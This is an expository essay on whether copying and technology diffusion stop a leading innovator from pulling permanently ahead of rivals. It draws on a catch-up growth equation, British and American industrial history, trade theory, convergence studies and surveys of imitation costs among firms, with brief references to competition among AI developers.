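# Whether imitation and diffusion stop a single innovator from pulling far ahead of rivals

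## The question, and how a lead is measured

Some countries, firms and research groups improve their technology faster than others, and the others usually learn from them. The question is whether copying keeps the fastest innovator within its rivals' reach, or whether that innovator can pull away for good. Economists have studied the balance between innovation and copying since the 1960s, to explain why some poor countries catch up with the richest while others do not, and why inventors so often lose their markets to latecomers. The question came up again in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), where some people expect that a single developer could one day improve its systems too quickly for anyone else to compete.

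The leader is whoever is ahead at a given time, and a follower is a rival behind the leader. Imitation means deliberately copying a rival's product or method, legally or not. Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a study of why innovators lose out to later entrants, gives the example of Royal Crown. This small drinks company brought out the first diet cola, and Coca-Cola and Pepsi-Cola followed almost at once.

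Diffusion is broader than imitation and covers the spread of knowledge by any route, whether or not anyone sets out to copy. American farmers in the mid-twentieth century heard about new techniques from the Department of Agriculture, farm journals, the radio and seed companies, and the less educated among them sensibly waited until a better-educated friend had tried a technique and profited from it. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, built a theory on that observation. The same farmers illustrate a spillover, which is a benefit that one party's research gives to others who did not pay for it. The first farmer to plant a new seed risks a bad harvest, and the neighbours learn whether the seed is any good without taking that risk.

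Appropriability is the extent to which an innovator can keep the gains from its innovation. Teece's examples of the two extremes are the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, which the company can keep secret while selling the drink, and the simplex algorithm, a mathematical procedure for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, which is almost impossible to protect.

### Profiting, staying in front and breaking away

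People who argue about technological leads tend to confuse three claims: that the leader profits, that it stays ahead, and that it gets so far ahead that its rivals no longer matter. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the next.

Profit does not directly measure how far ahead of its rivals a company is. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that American producers kept very little of the benefit from new technology between 1948 and 2001, and that most of it went to consumers. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Who Gains from Innovation?*, puts the producers' share at about 2.2 percent of the total surplus. A company could keep two cents of every dollar of benefit it creates and still be ten years ahead of its nearest rival. A company can also profit without a technical lead. Teece points out that nobody considered the architecture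 or the components of IBM's 1981 personal computer advanced, and IBM had shipped more than 500,000 of them by the end of 1984.

How long a leader stays in front is a separate question from how far ahead it is. The British firm EMI developed the CAT scanner, which builds cross-sectional pictures of the body, and introduced it in the United States in 1973. Within six years EMI had lost the market lead, and by the eighth year it had left the business. Other leaders have stayed in front for decades without leaving everyone else behind. In *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) compared productivity growth in 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, with the United States as the leader. Most of the other countries narrowed the gap with the United States, but it was still the leader at the end of the period.

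Evidence on breaking away is the hardest to find, partly because some economists' models rule it out by assumption. *R&D Heterogeneity and Countercyclical Productivity Dispersion* (2021) models two competing firms climbing a "technology ladder", with an "Automatic Catching Up" assumption that keeps the distance between them below a fixed maximum. Earlier models contain similar caps, in one case of a single rung. These caps simplify the mathematics and are harmless for many purposes, but a model that assumes a maximum lead is not evidence that runaway leads don't happen.

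### Capability and time

An innovator's lead can be measured in three ways. The capability gap is how much better the leader is than the follower on some scale at one moment. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time is how long the follower would take to match the leader if the leader stopped improving today. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses these names for rival AI programmes, but the idea of measuring a lead in years as well as in level is much older.

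*A New Measure of Disparities in Development* (Sicherl, 1987) measures the gap between men's and women's wages both as a percentage and as a time lag. In Sicherl's data, men earned 37 percent more than women in 1976 and had already reached the women's 1976 wage in 1969, so women lagged by seven years. Under steady growth, the lag equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of men's to women's wages, divided by the growth rate. Sicherl's figures imply growth of about 4.5 percent a year. If wages had been growing at 9 percent, the same 37 percent gap would have been a lag of only three and a half years.

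He also distinguished the number of years since the leader passed the follower's present position from the number of years the follower will need to reach the leader's. In his illustration, men had passed the women's current wage 12 years earlier, while women needed another 10 years to reach the men's current wage. The numbers differ because the first depends on how fast the leader grew in the past and the second on how fast the follower will grow.

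A lead in time can shrink while a lead in level grows, as happened over the past two centuries. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, traced 25 major technologies through 139 countries. The average technology took an estimated 42 years to arrive in a country after its invention, and the difference in arrival times between rich and poor countries shrank over the period. But the difference in how intensively they used each technology grew. Telephones, for example, reached poor countries with a shorter delay after rich ones than earlier inventions had, but poor countries then installed far fewer of them relative to their size. Someone who looked only at arrival dates would have concluded that poor countries were catching up. Comin and Mestieri calculate that these patterns of diffusion account for about three quarters of the growth in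 the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. Intensity of use differs somewhat from capability, since it measures how much of a technology a country uses rather than how good its best machine is.

### The catch-up equation

A single equation connects all three measures. An early version appears in Nelson and Phelps's 1966 paper, which contains two models of how everyday practice follows the best available technology. In the simpler one, practice trails the frontier by a fixed number of years, and the delay is shorter where managers are better educated. Nelson and Phelps found this unsatisfactory because the delay should depend on how much there is to gain from the techniques not yet in use. In their second model, practice improves at a rate proportional to its distance from the frontier. A follower far behind has a lot to adopt and improves quickly. As it gets closer,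 it slows down until it is improving exactly as fast as the frontier and the gap stays constant, so it never catches up unless the frontier stops moving.

Nelson and Phelps's follower does no research of its own. Benhabib and Spiegel added that, and the version below does too. It measures capability on a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances mean equal ratios, so that going from 1 to 2 counts for as much as going from 50 to 100. The leader grows at rate g. The follower grows at rate f through its own work, and diffusion closes a share d of the gap per year. If G is the gap, then

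change in G per year = g − f − d × G

The gap stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at G = (g − f)/d.

Suppose that g = 1, f = 0.4 and d = 1.2 per year. On this scale, a growth rate of 1 means that the leader's capability multiplies by about 2.7 each year. The follower's capability would multiply by about 1.5 on its own. The value of d is a continuous rate, equivalent to roughly 10 percent of the remaining gap each month. With these numbers the gap settles at 0.6/1.2 = 0.5, and the leader is then about 1.65 times as capable as the follower.

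In this equation, the size of the original head start eventually stops affecting the lead. A leader that began ten times as capable as the follower would be only about 1.7 times as capable after three years. The lead from a one-off breakthrough fades, and a leader stays ahead only by continuing to do research faster than the follower.

The leader covers 0.5 units in half a year, so the calendar lag is 6 months. If the leader stopped, however, the follower would take longer than that to draw level:

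catch-up time = (1/d) × ln(1 + d × G/f) = (1/1.2) × ln(1 + 1.2 × 0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.76 years

That is about 9 months. On the day the leader stops, the follower is still growing at a rate of 1, with 0.4 coming from its own research and 0.6 from diffusion from the leader. At that rate it would catch up in 6 months, but diffusion slows as the gap narrows because there is less left to learn. After 6 months the leader is still about 13 percent ahead, and the follower's growth rate has dropped to about 0.55. The follower covers the last stretch almost entirely through its own research, without which it would keep getting closer but never catch up.

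Changing the rates shows how badly a lead in months can mislead as a guide to a lead in capability.

| Case | g | f | d | Leader's capability relative to follower's | Calendar lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base example | 1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.65 times | 6 months | 9 months |
| Both sides' own growth doubles | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.7 times | 6 months | 9 months |
| Own growth triples, diffusion speeds up by half | 3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.7 times | 4 months | 6 months |
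| Diffusion slows to a quarter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 7.4 times | 24 months | 37 months |

If both sides' own growth doubles, the leader goes from 1.65 to 2.7 times the follower's capability, but the lead measured in months stays the same. If own growth triples and diffusion speeds up by half, the lead in months shrinks, so an observer counting months would report that the follower was closing in.

### What the equation takes for granted

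With d fixed, the gap in this equation always settles at a finite size, though that size may be very large if diffusion is slow enough. This conclusion depends on three assumptions, each open to doubt.

One assumption is that d is constant. Benhabib and Spiegel compared Nelson and Phelps's form of diffusion with a logistic form, in which learning gets harder as the leader gets further ahead. The two equations look similar, but under the logistic form diffusion can never add more than d to the follower's growth rate, however wide the gap. With d = 0.5 in the base example, the leader ends up 3.3 times as capable as the follower under the constant-share equation, a large but stable lead. Under the logistic form, the follower's growth rate is at most 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, against the leader's 1, so the follower falls further behind every year.

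The country data favoured the logistic form. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated that in 1960 a population needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling to gain on the United States. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. Benhabib and Spiegel note that this is not a formal test, because they estimated the threshold from the same growth records they checked it against. By 1995 only four countries were still below the threshold (Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger), so falling behind permanently seems to have been a risk for the weakest followers rather than the usual outcome.

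Diffusion can also weaken over time. Akcigit and Ates (2020), in *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?*, asked why, since the 1980s, the productivity gap between the best American firms and the rest has widened, fewer new firms have entered, and profits have taken a larger share of income. They fitted a model of competing firms to the data and tested several explanations. Only slower diffusion from leaders to laggards reproduced the direction of every trend. In their model, followers who are far behind also get discouraged and cut back their own research, so f falls when the gap is large. They infer the slowdown in diffusion from the model rather than observing it directly. As supporting evidence, they report that the 1 percent of firms with the most patents bought 30 percent of the patents traded in the 1980s and 55 percent by 2010, which is consistent with slower diffusion but does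 not prove it.

The equation also assumes that followers can copy everything, which Teece gives reasons to doubt. Some know-how is tacit, meaning that people who have it cannot write it down and have to demonstrate it in person. And an idea usually earns nothing without complementary assets, the other things needed to profit from it, such as factories, distribution and after-sales service. If diffusion works on only part of what makes the leader better, the follower has to match the rest by its own efforts, and that part of the gap keeps growing as long as f is below g. In *Productivity across Industries and Countries*, Bernard and Jones (1996) found roughly this kind of split among 14 industrial countries between 1970 and 1987, with productivity converging in services but not in manufacturing. Difficulty of copying is only one possible reason for that, and a puzzling one, because factory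 methods would seem easier to study from abroad than most services.

The last assumption is that the leader's growth does not feed on itself. Nelson and Phelps have the frontier advancing at a constant rate for reasons outside their model. Suppose instead that capability speeds up research, so that each unit of it adds an amount k to the growth rate of whoever has it. The leader has G units more than the follower, so its advantage in growth rises by k × G, and the equation becomes

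change in G per year = g − f − (d − k) × G

If k is smaller than d, the gap still settles, but at a larger value. In the base example, setting k to 0.6 doubles that value from 0.5 to 1. If k is larger than d, the gap keeps widening at an increasing rate, even though the follower copies as fast as before. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does research that produces better AI, which then does the research, would raise k. Whether it would raise k above d depends on how fast rivals can copy the results.

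## Industrial countries, 1770s to 1990s: specialisation, trade and latecomers

The longest record of rivals copying a leader comes from industrial countries, and it begins with Britain. In the late eighteenth century, British mills spun cotton on machines that no other country had. To keep it that way, Parliament passed four statutes between 1774 and 1786 banning the export of machines and tools used in the cotton, steel and iron industries. A notice in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, extended the penalties to machine parts, models and plans. Other laws forbade skilled workers to emigrate.

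Technology spread despite the bans, mostly through people. Samuel Slater had been an apprentice in a Derbyshire mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machines. He sailed for the United States in 1789, and by the end of 1790 he had rebuilt the machinery in Rhode Island from memory, with the help of local craftsmen. Arkwright had opened his first water-powered mill in 1771, so the American calendar lag in this kind of spinning was about 19 years. Using Board of Trade records, Jeremy found in *Damming the Flood* that the bans became unenforceable over time.

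Parliament let workers emigrate from 1824 but kept some restrictions on exporting machinery until 1843. For two decades, an engineer could legally leave Britain and build abroad a machine that he might not be allowed to export. Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery* records one member's complaint, in an 1826 parliamentary debate, that machine-makers had £20,000 of orders they could not fill while their most skilful workmen left the country. A few years later, in *On the Exportation of Machinery*, the mathematician Charles Babbage called the ban a sacrifice of the people who made machines. So some of the leading country's own firms stood to profit from diffusion and lobbied for it.

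British secrecy was also less of an obstacle than it seems. Comin and Mestieri estimate that mechanical spinning reached the countries in their data an average of 130 years after 1779, or in about 1909. Even if the bans had worked perfectly, they could explain only the first half of that delay.

### How Britain lost the lead

Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, reproduce estimates of income per head by the economic historian Angus Maddison. The table gives British income in 1970 US dollars and the other countries' incomes as a percentage of it:

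| Year | Britain, in dollars | United States, % of Britain | Japan, % of Britain | Netherlands, % of Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 288 | – | – | 153 |
| 1820 | 454 | 82 | 55 | 88 |
| 1870 | 972 | 79 | 26 | 85 |
| 1950 | 2,094 | 153 | 28 | 85 |
| 1979 | 3,981 | 152 | 111 | 110 |

American income per head was about a fifth below Britain's in 1870 and about 50 percent above it in 1950. The growth rates in *Divergence, Big Time* (Pritchett, 1997) imply that the United States caught up around 1916. *Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare* (Baumol, 1986) similarly dates the American lead in output per hour of work from about the First World War. Germany's income per head was 59 percent of Britain's in 1870 and, on Pritchett's figures, drew level only around 1962, after two world wars.

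These dates are rough because they assume steady growth within long periods, and income per head is an imprecise measure of technology. Australia had a higher income per head than Britain in 1870 because of its wool and gold, but it was not the industrial leader. Britain also fell behind much sooner in some industries. For example, German steel output passed Britain's in the 1890s.

Losing the lead did not make Britain poorer. Its share of world manufacturing exports fell from 43 percent in 1880 to 9 percent in 1973, according to Baumol, but its output per hour worked rose almost sevenfold between 1870 and 1979.

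The table also contains a small example of a lead in time shrinking while the lead in level barely changed. American income was 1.53 times British income in 1950 and 1.52 times in 1979. But if American growth was steady between the dates in the table, Britain's calendar lag fell from about 24 years to 19, because American incomes grew faster after 1950 than before.

### What trade does to the gap

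Followers can buy what a leader's machines produce instead of copying the machines. David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage (1817) explains why two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is worse at producing everything.

Suppose a worker in the leading country can make 10 machines or 10 bolts of cloth in a year, and a worker in the following country can make 1 machine or 5 bolts. The leader is ten times as good at machines and twice as good at cloth. To make one more machine, the leader gives up 1 bolt, while the follower gives up 5. At any price between 1 and 5 bolts per machine, both countries gain if the leader specialises in machines and the follower in cloth.

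Give each country 100 workers. Before trade, 80 of the leader's workers make machines and 20 make cloth, and the follower splits its workers equally. Then both specialise and trade at 2 bolts per machine:

| | Leader's machines | Leader's cloth | Follower's machines | Follower's cloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 800 | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Output after specialising | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
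| After swapping 120 machines for 240 bolts | 880 | 240 | 120 | 260 |

Both countries now have more of both goods. Ricardo's argument proves that both gain from trade however far ahead the leader is, but not that the gap stays small. Nobody in the follower country has learned to make machines any faster, and a worker in the leading country still produces goods worth 20 bolts a year, compared with 5 for a worker in the follower country.

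The productivity gap can even grow without changing relative incomes. Suppose the leader doubles its output to 20 machines per worker and the price of a machine halves to 1 bolt. The leader is now 20 times as good as the follower at making machines, up from 10 times. But its worker still earns the equivalent of 20 bolts and the follower's worker still earns 5, so their relative incomes don't change. The follower's worker is better off, because a year's cloth now buys 5 machines instead of 2.5. Brezis and colleagues get the same result in a fuller model, in which consumers spend a fixed share of their income on manufactures. In that model, relative wages stay constant however far the leader's productivity pulls ahead, as long as each country keeps to its own goods.

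So trade spreads the benefits of innovation without necessarily spreading the ability to innovate. It also leaves the follower dependent on the leader. If the leader stopped selling machines, the follower would have to go back to making them at one per worker. The leader would lose too, and Robin Hanson later used the gains from specialisation to argue against the idea of a self-sufficient innovator.

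### Suppliers that serve everyone

Specialisation can also spread the ability itself when the specialist is a supplier. A firm that makes tools for other manufacturers usually wants as many customers as it can get, including firms that compete with each other. It uses what it learns from solving one customer's problem to improve the machines it sells to others.

The best-known historical case comes from Rosenberg's *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963). Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, are power-driven machines that cut and shape metal parts. Rosenberg noticed that American industries with very different products needed much the same operations, a pattern he called technological convergence. Hintz, writing for the National Museum of American History, gives the example of a revolver's trigger and a sewing machine's bobbin, which need similar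 forging and milling.

Techniques therefore moved from industry to industry. Gunmakers shaped hot metal by hammering it into dies, and sewing-machine makers had taken up the method by 1856. The manufacturer Albert Pope produced his first bicycles in 1878 in a corner of a sewing-machine factory in Hartford, Connecticut. Toolmakers developed a new lathe for bicycle wheel hubs, and locomotive builders then used it to make crankpins. When demand for bicycles fell, many bicycle firms switched to making cars.

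The same machines spread across borders. In 1853 a British commission visiting American arms factories was struck by a lathe for carving gunstocks, which was apparently still unknown in England more than thirty years after its invention. The British government bought a set of these machines from a Massachusetts firm. The sewing machine spread faster. The London exhibition of 1851 had only two sewing machines, both very imperfect, but the Paris exhibition of 1867 had 87 sewing machine exhibitors, including 27 French, 21 American and 12 English.

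Before there were many specialised suppliers, even neighbours might not know each other's methods. Thomson (2010), in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*, reports that around 1820 a few American workshops were using metal-cutting lathes to build textile machinery, but machinists in Philadelphia had never heard of them. By 1929 the machine tool industry had 280 firms and 47,000 workers. Thomson also found that knowledge spread through workers trained at Brown and Sharpe, a leading Rhode Island firm, who left to found inventive firms of their own.

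The spread of improvements to rivals depends heavily on suppliers being independent. *Technological change in ICT* (Bresnahan, 2019), which applies Rosenberg's ideas to computing, emphasises that the shared pool of knowledge forms in a competitive supplier industry. A leader that owned its toolmaker, or bought all of its output, could keep the improvements from its rivals. Suppliers can also pass on only the knowledge built into a machine, so a buyer of the gunstock lathe still had to learn how to organise a factory around it.

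### Advantages of coming late

Some economists went further and argued that followers have advantages the leader lacks. Thorstein Veblen made this case in *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution* (1915). British engineers had built the country's railways around small goods wagons, and switching to larger ones would have meant rebuilding track, sidings and terminals. Germany had fewer old installations and could start with the newer designs. Britain's earlier investment was sensible at the time, but it raised the cost of changing later.

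Alexander Gerschenkron (1952) put more weight on the backlog of existing technology. A country far behind can adopt in one generation what the leader took several to invent, so its industry can grow in a sudden spurt. The catch-up equation uses the same reasoning. Gerschenkron added that a backward country can use the backlog only if it finds substitutes for whatever it lacks. German banks raised the capital for heavy industry that British manufacturers had largely found for themselves, and in Russia, which was further behind, the state raised it.

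Raymond Vernon's product cycle (1966) describes how a technology might leave the leading country through ordinary business. An American firm develops a product for rich American customers and keeps production near them while the design is still changing. At first it exports the product. Once the design settles and foreign demand grows, the firm builds plants abroad, and their output replaces the exports. Under this theory, the leading country is the only producer of each new product for a while and must keep inventing to stay ahead.

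By the 1970s that period of exclusivity had become short. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, asked 23 American firms how they expected to exploit new technology abroad in the first five years. They expected to use a foreign subsidiary for 74 percent of their projects and exports for only 15 percent. Between 1969 and 1978, about three quarters of the technologies that American firms transferred to subsidiaries in developed countries were less than five years old. Overseas production of new products often began within a year of the American launch.

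When a firm transfers a technology to a foreign subsidiary, the technology reaches another country but stays within the firm. The lag between countries can therefore fall to a year while rival firms remain as far behind as before. Mansfield's firms were aware of this difference. Among the chemical companies, the expected share of exports was only 4 percent for entirely new products but 83 percent for entirely new processes. Firms preferred to keep processes at home because they could buy and examine a competitor's product but could not easily find out whether a foreign factory was illegally using their process.

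### How a leader can be overtaken without imitation

Brezis and colleagues offer a more formal argument for latecomers. Their model has two countries, Britain and the United States, with equal workforces that are equally good at growing food. In manufacturing, productivity rises with experience, though by less and less as a technology matures, and the experience stays in the country where people acquired it.

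Suppose consumers everywhere spend 60 percent of their income on manufactures and the rest on food, and Britain starts well ahead in manufacturing. Britain then makes all the manufactures and the United States grows all the food. British wages are 1.5 times American wages, matching the 60 to 40 split in spending. Because only British workers get practice in manufacturing, specialisation would keep widening Britain's lead if nothing else happened.

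Then a new technology becomes available to both countries. It has more potential than the old one, but nobody has experience with it. If a British worker makes 10 units a year with the old technology and would make 8 with the new one, British firms stay with the old one. A far-sighted firm might want to switch early to learn, but in the model its British competitors would also learn everything it learned, so it would lose output without gaining an advantage over them.

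American firms can undercut British manufacturers despite being less productive, because American wages are two thirds of British wages and 8 units is more than two thirds of 10. They start producing, and they learn quickly because the technology is new. American productivity passes 10, and once it is more than 1.5 times Britain's, American firms make all the manufactures and Britain grows food. The next breakthrough could reverse the two countries' positions again.

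This kind of overtaking requires a large wage difference and a new technology that looks worse to experienced producers at first but can improve enough to surpass the old one. Experience with the old technology must also be of little use with the new one. If the new technology had started at 6 units instead of 8, American firms could not have undercut anyone, and neither country would have adopted it. If British experience had carried over, British firms would have switched first and kept the lead.

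In this model, the follower overtakes the leader because it has less reason to stay with the old technology. Neither copies the other, so a leader could keep every secret and still lose its position. Between breakthroughs, however, the leader pulls further ahead, and the model does not determine how long it will be until the next one.

The Dutch case fits the model reasonably well. In 1700 Dutch income per head was about 1.5 times Britain's, and in 1776 Adam Smith still described Dutch wages as higher. Dutch merchants were strong in shipping, banking and trade, and they left cotton spinning to the poorer English. The American case fits less well. A British report on the Philadelphia exhibition of 1876, quoted by Rosenberg, described American goods as very cheap to produce even though the workers earned high pay. Special-purpose machinery, not low wages, kept costs down. Brezis and colleagues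 also suggested that Japan might be overtaking the United States, but Japanese income per head, adjusted for price differences, never reached the American level.

### The dispute over convergence

Baumol's 1986 paper seemed to show that followers catch up almost automatically. He used Maddison's figures on output per hour of work in 16 industrial countries from 1870 to 1979. In 1870 the leader, Australia, produced about eight times as much per hour as Japan, which was last. By 1979 the United States led and Japan was still last, but the ratio had fallen to about two. The lower a country's productivity in 1870, the faster it grew afterwards, and the 1870 level accounted statistically for 88 percent of the variation in growth rates.

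Baumol's explanation was that innovations spill over to countries that make similar goods. If carmakers in one country get a better robot, carmakers elsewhere must obtain it, imitate it or find a substitute to avoid losing their customers. A country that makes no cars faces no such pressure and has no use for the robot. He expected poor countries to benefit much less, and they did. Among 72 countries between 1950 and 1980, those that started poorer did not grow faster on the whole. Average income per head grew by 3.1 percent a year in the industrial countries and 1.5 percent in the low-income ones.

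The close fit among the 16 countries was partly an artefact, as Baumol acknowledged. Maddison had calculated the 1870 figures by working backwards from later ones with estimated growth rates. If he overestimated a country's growth, he also underestimated its starting level, which made the country look like a successful follower.

J. Bradford De Long raised a more serious objection in 1988, that Maddison's 16 countries were all rich by the 1970s. A country that was poor in 1870 could be in the sample only if it had grown quickly, so the sample was bound to show catching up. De Long instead picked countries that had looked promising in 1870, which added disappointments such as Argentina, Chile and Portugal and removed Japan. With this sample, most of the evidence for convergence disappeared.

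Baumol partly answered De Long's criticism by selecting the richest countries by their incomes in 1950 or 1960, before their later growth was known. These countries still converged, though less strongly. De Long's criticism therefore refutes the idea that any reasonably prosperous country will catch up over a century, but there is still good evidence that rich industrial countries drew closer together after the Second World War.

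Pritchett studied poor countries, most of which have no reliable records for 1870, so he estimated the lowest income a country could have had. He put this minimum at $250 per person a year in 1985 prices, based on records of the poorest societies ever measured, the cost of enough food to live on, and the link between income and infant deaths. Income per head in the United States increased almost ninefold between 1870 and 1990. Chad's was $399 in 1990. If it had grown as fast as in the United States, it would have started at about $46, which is too little to survive on, so Chad must have grown more slowly. Pritchett estimates that income per head in the richest country was 8.7 times that in the poorest in 1870 and 45 times in 1990.

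Pritchett's conclusion is hard to dispute and does not depend on the exact minimum, but it concerns the gap between the leader and the last follower. A leader's ability to dominate depends more on its closest rivals, and incomes among the 17 rich countries in his data became steadily more equal from 1870 to 1994.

Comin and Mestieri's work on individual technologies helps explain how poor countries could fall behind while inventions were reaching them faster. The average delay in arrival fell from 130 years for mechanical spinning to 14 for mobile phones and 6 for the internet. But after adjusting for poorer countries buying less of everything, the average country used spinning machinery at 83 percent of the Western level, cars at 27 percent and the internet at 47 percent. Late arrival accounts for much of the widening income gap in the nineteenth century, and low use accounts for it in the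 twentieth.

### The followers that caught up

The United States, Germany and Japan all overtook Britain in income per head, although Japan's was about a quarter of Britain's in 1870. South Korea and Taiwan began much later and grew by more than 6 percent a year from 1960 to the early 1990s. Few developing countries grew that fast. Of the 108 in Pritchett's data, only 11 grew faster than 4.2 percent a year between 1960 and 1990, and 40 grew by less than 1 percent.

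The successful followers invested heavily. Germany's stock of buildings and machinery grew thirtyfold between 1870 and 1979, while Britain's grew sixfold. Over roughly the same period, German real wages rose from well under half of British wages to 1.7 times their level. The successful followers also had workers with enough education to use foreign methods, and industries similar enough to the leader's to benefit from its inventions. The role of education matches the schooling threshold that Benhabib and Spiegel found. Economists later called the equivalent quality in a firm absorptive capacity. Past wealth did not make up for lacking these conditions, and in Argentina, which had once been rich, income per head grew by only 0.11 percent a year between 1980 and 1994, against 1.5 percent in the advanced countries.

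Copying alone cannot explain how a follower overtakes a leader. The economic historian Moses Abramovitz pointed out that changes of leadership are hard to reconcile with the convergence hypothesis. In the catch-up equation, a follower that has drawn level has nothing left to copy, so it gets ahead only if its own growth, f, exceeds the leader's, g. American manufacturers copied British spinning machinery in 1790, but by the 1850s they were building special-purpose machines that the British government wanted to buy.

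The leader's growth also did not reinforce itself enough to speed up. Pritchett fitted a simple trend to American income per head from 1870 to 1929 and extended it to 1994, and the prediction was off by only 10 percent. While Britain and later America led, their incomes grew by about 1 to 2.5 percent a year, slowly enough that a country starting decades behind could catch up within a lifetime or two.

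## Firms, 1960s to 2000: what copying costs and how long it takes

Firms can catch up with a leader in their industry much faster than countries, which took decades, and economists began to measure how fast in the 1960s. In an early study, Mansfield followed the spread of twelve important innovations, such as new mining machines and steel mills, among major American firms in coal, steel, railways and brewing. It usually took more than ten years after an innovation's first commercial use for all of these firms in an industry to begin using it.

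Slow adoption does not prove that a technique is hard to copy. These firms were mostly buying equipment, and a coal company that waits eight years to buy a mining machine may only be waiting for its old ones to wear out. Judging how hard copying is requires evidence from firms that tried to bring out a rival's product.

### The price of a copy

In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield describes the first study of the cost and time of imitation, which he published with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner in 1981. They collected data on 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products. For the other 14, the innovating firm estimated how much a copy would cost and how long it would take. The cost of imitation covered everything from applied research to building the factory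 and launching the product, including designing around any patent. Imitation time ran from the start of the imitator's research to the day its version went on sale.

On average, a copy cost about 65 percent as much as the original and took about 70 percent as long. For about half of the products, however, the copy cost either less than 40 percent as much as the original or more than 90 percent. For about one product in seven, copying was no cheaper than inventing, even though the copy was no better than the original. In many of those cases, rivals lacked know-how that the innovator had gained from years of making related products, and they could not find it in any patent.

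The 65 percent overstates how much of the research an imitator has to repeat, because even a firm that got the idea for free would have to build a factory and find customers. Mansfield found that much of the variation in this percentage between products depended on the share of the innovator's spending that went to research, and on whether the product was a drug that needed regulatory approval.

Patents often made little difference. Rivals copied 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years. The firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of copying by 11 percent, or by about 30 percent for prescription drugs. They thought patents had delayed the first imitator by no more than a few months in about half of the cases, but by four years or more in about 15 percent.

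Rivals were more likely to copy a product within four years if copying it was cheap compared with inventing it. Industries where copying was cheap also tended to be less concentrated, meaning that the largest firms had a smaller share of sales. Mansfield called this relationship relatively close but noted that the data were limited. It is some evidence that copying keeps single firms from dominating, though a concentrated industry may also have fewer firms able to make a good copy.

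Innovation could still be profitable despite copying. In a separate study of 17 innovations, Mansfield and his colleagues estimated a median annual return of 25 percent for the innovator and 56 percent for society as a whole.

### How quickly rivals find out

Imitation time measures how long the imitator works, but how far behind the imitator finishes also depends on when it starts. If a copy takes three and a half years, a rival that starts on launch day will be three and a half years late, while one that hears about the project two years before the launch and starts at once will be only a year and a half late.

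In a 1985 study, Mansfield asked 100 American firms how soon their rivals learned what they were doing. Rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. Many development projects last longer than 18 months, so rivals often knew what was coming before it went on sale, though not necessarily how to build it.

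Scientific knowledge seems to take longer to spread, at least when measured by citations. James Adams, Roger Clemmons and Paula Stephan (2006) found that the most common lag between a firm's scientific paper and a citation by another firm was 3.3 years, compared with 4.8 years for technology. These lags include the time the citing firm needs to do its own work and publish it, so it could still have heard of the earlier work within a year or so.

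### What research managers reported

*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) covered far more industries than Mansfield had. The researchers asked 650 research managers in 130 lines of business about typical cases in each industry rather than particular products. A copy counted only if it was good enough to have a significant effect on the market. The table summarises the median answers for new products in the industries with usable data.

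| Kind of new product | Most common cost of a copy, % of innovator's research cost | Most common time | Industries answering "more than three years" or "not possible in time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 76–100 | 1–3 years | 57 of 129 |
| Major, unpatented | 51–75 | 1–3 years | 15 of 129 |
| Typical, patented | 51–75 | 1–3 years | 13 of 129 |
| Typical, unpatented | 26–50 | 6–12 months | 5 of 129 |

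The answers for new manufacturing processes were similar. An ordinary improvement gave the innovator a lead of perhaps a year, and a major one gave it one to three years, or longer with a good patent. In most industries, managers thought only three to five firms could duplicate a major new product, and in 27 industries they thought two or fewer could. A leader's position may therefore depend on only a handful of competitors.

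The survey answers are opinions, and managers disagreed a good deal even within an industry. The economist Zvi Griliches, commenting on the paper, doubted that one manager's five on a seven-point scale meant the same as another's. That objection applies less to the figures in months and percentages than to the ratings below. Another commentator, Richard Gilbert, pointed out that firms that had already failed could not answer the survey. His objection matters more here, because if a leader had got so far ahead that its rivals closed, nobody would have been left to report how hard it was to copy.

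Levin and colleagues also asked respondents to rate how well various methods protected the advantage from an innovation, on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, put a similar question to 1,478 research laboratories in 1994, eleven years after the first survey, but asked for the percentage of innovations that each method had protected effectively.

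| Method | 1983, products (1–7) | 1983, processes (1–7) | 1994, products (%) | 1994, processes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents against copying | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35 | 23 |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51 | 51 |
| Being first (lead time) | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53 | 38 |
| Learning faster through production | 5.1 | 5.0 | – | – |
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 4.6 | 43 | 31 |
| Manufacturing facilities and skill | – | – | 46 | 43 |

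In 1983, managers trusted being first, learning quickly and serving customers well more than any legal barrier. Being first was useful even where rivals could copy quickly. Managers' ratings of lead time barely correlated with how long copying took or how much it cost.

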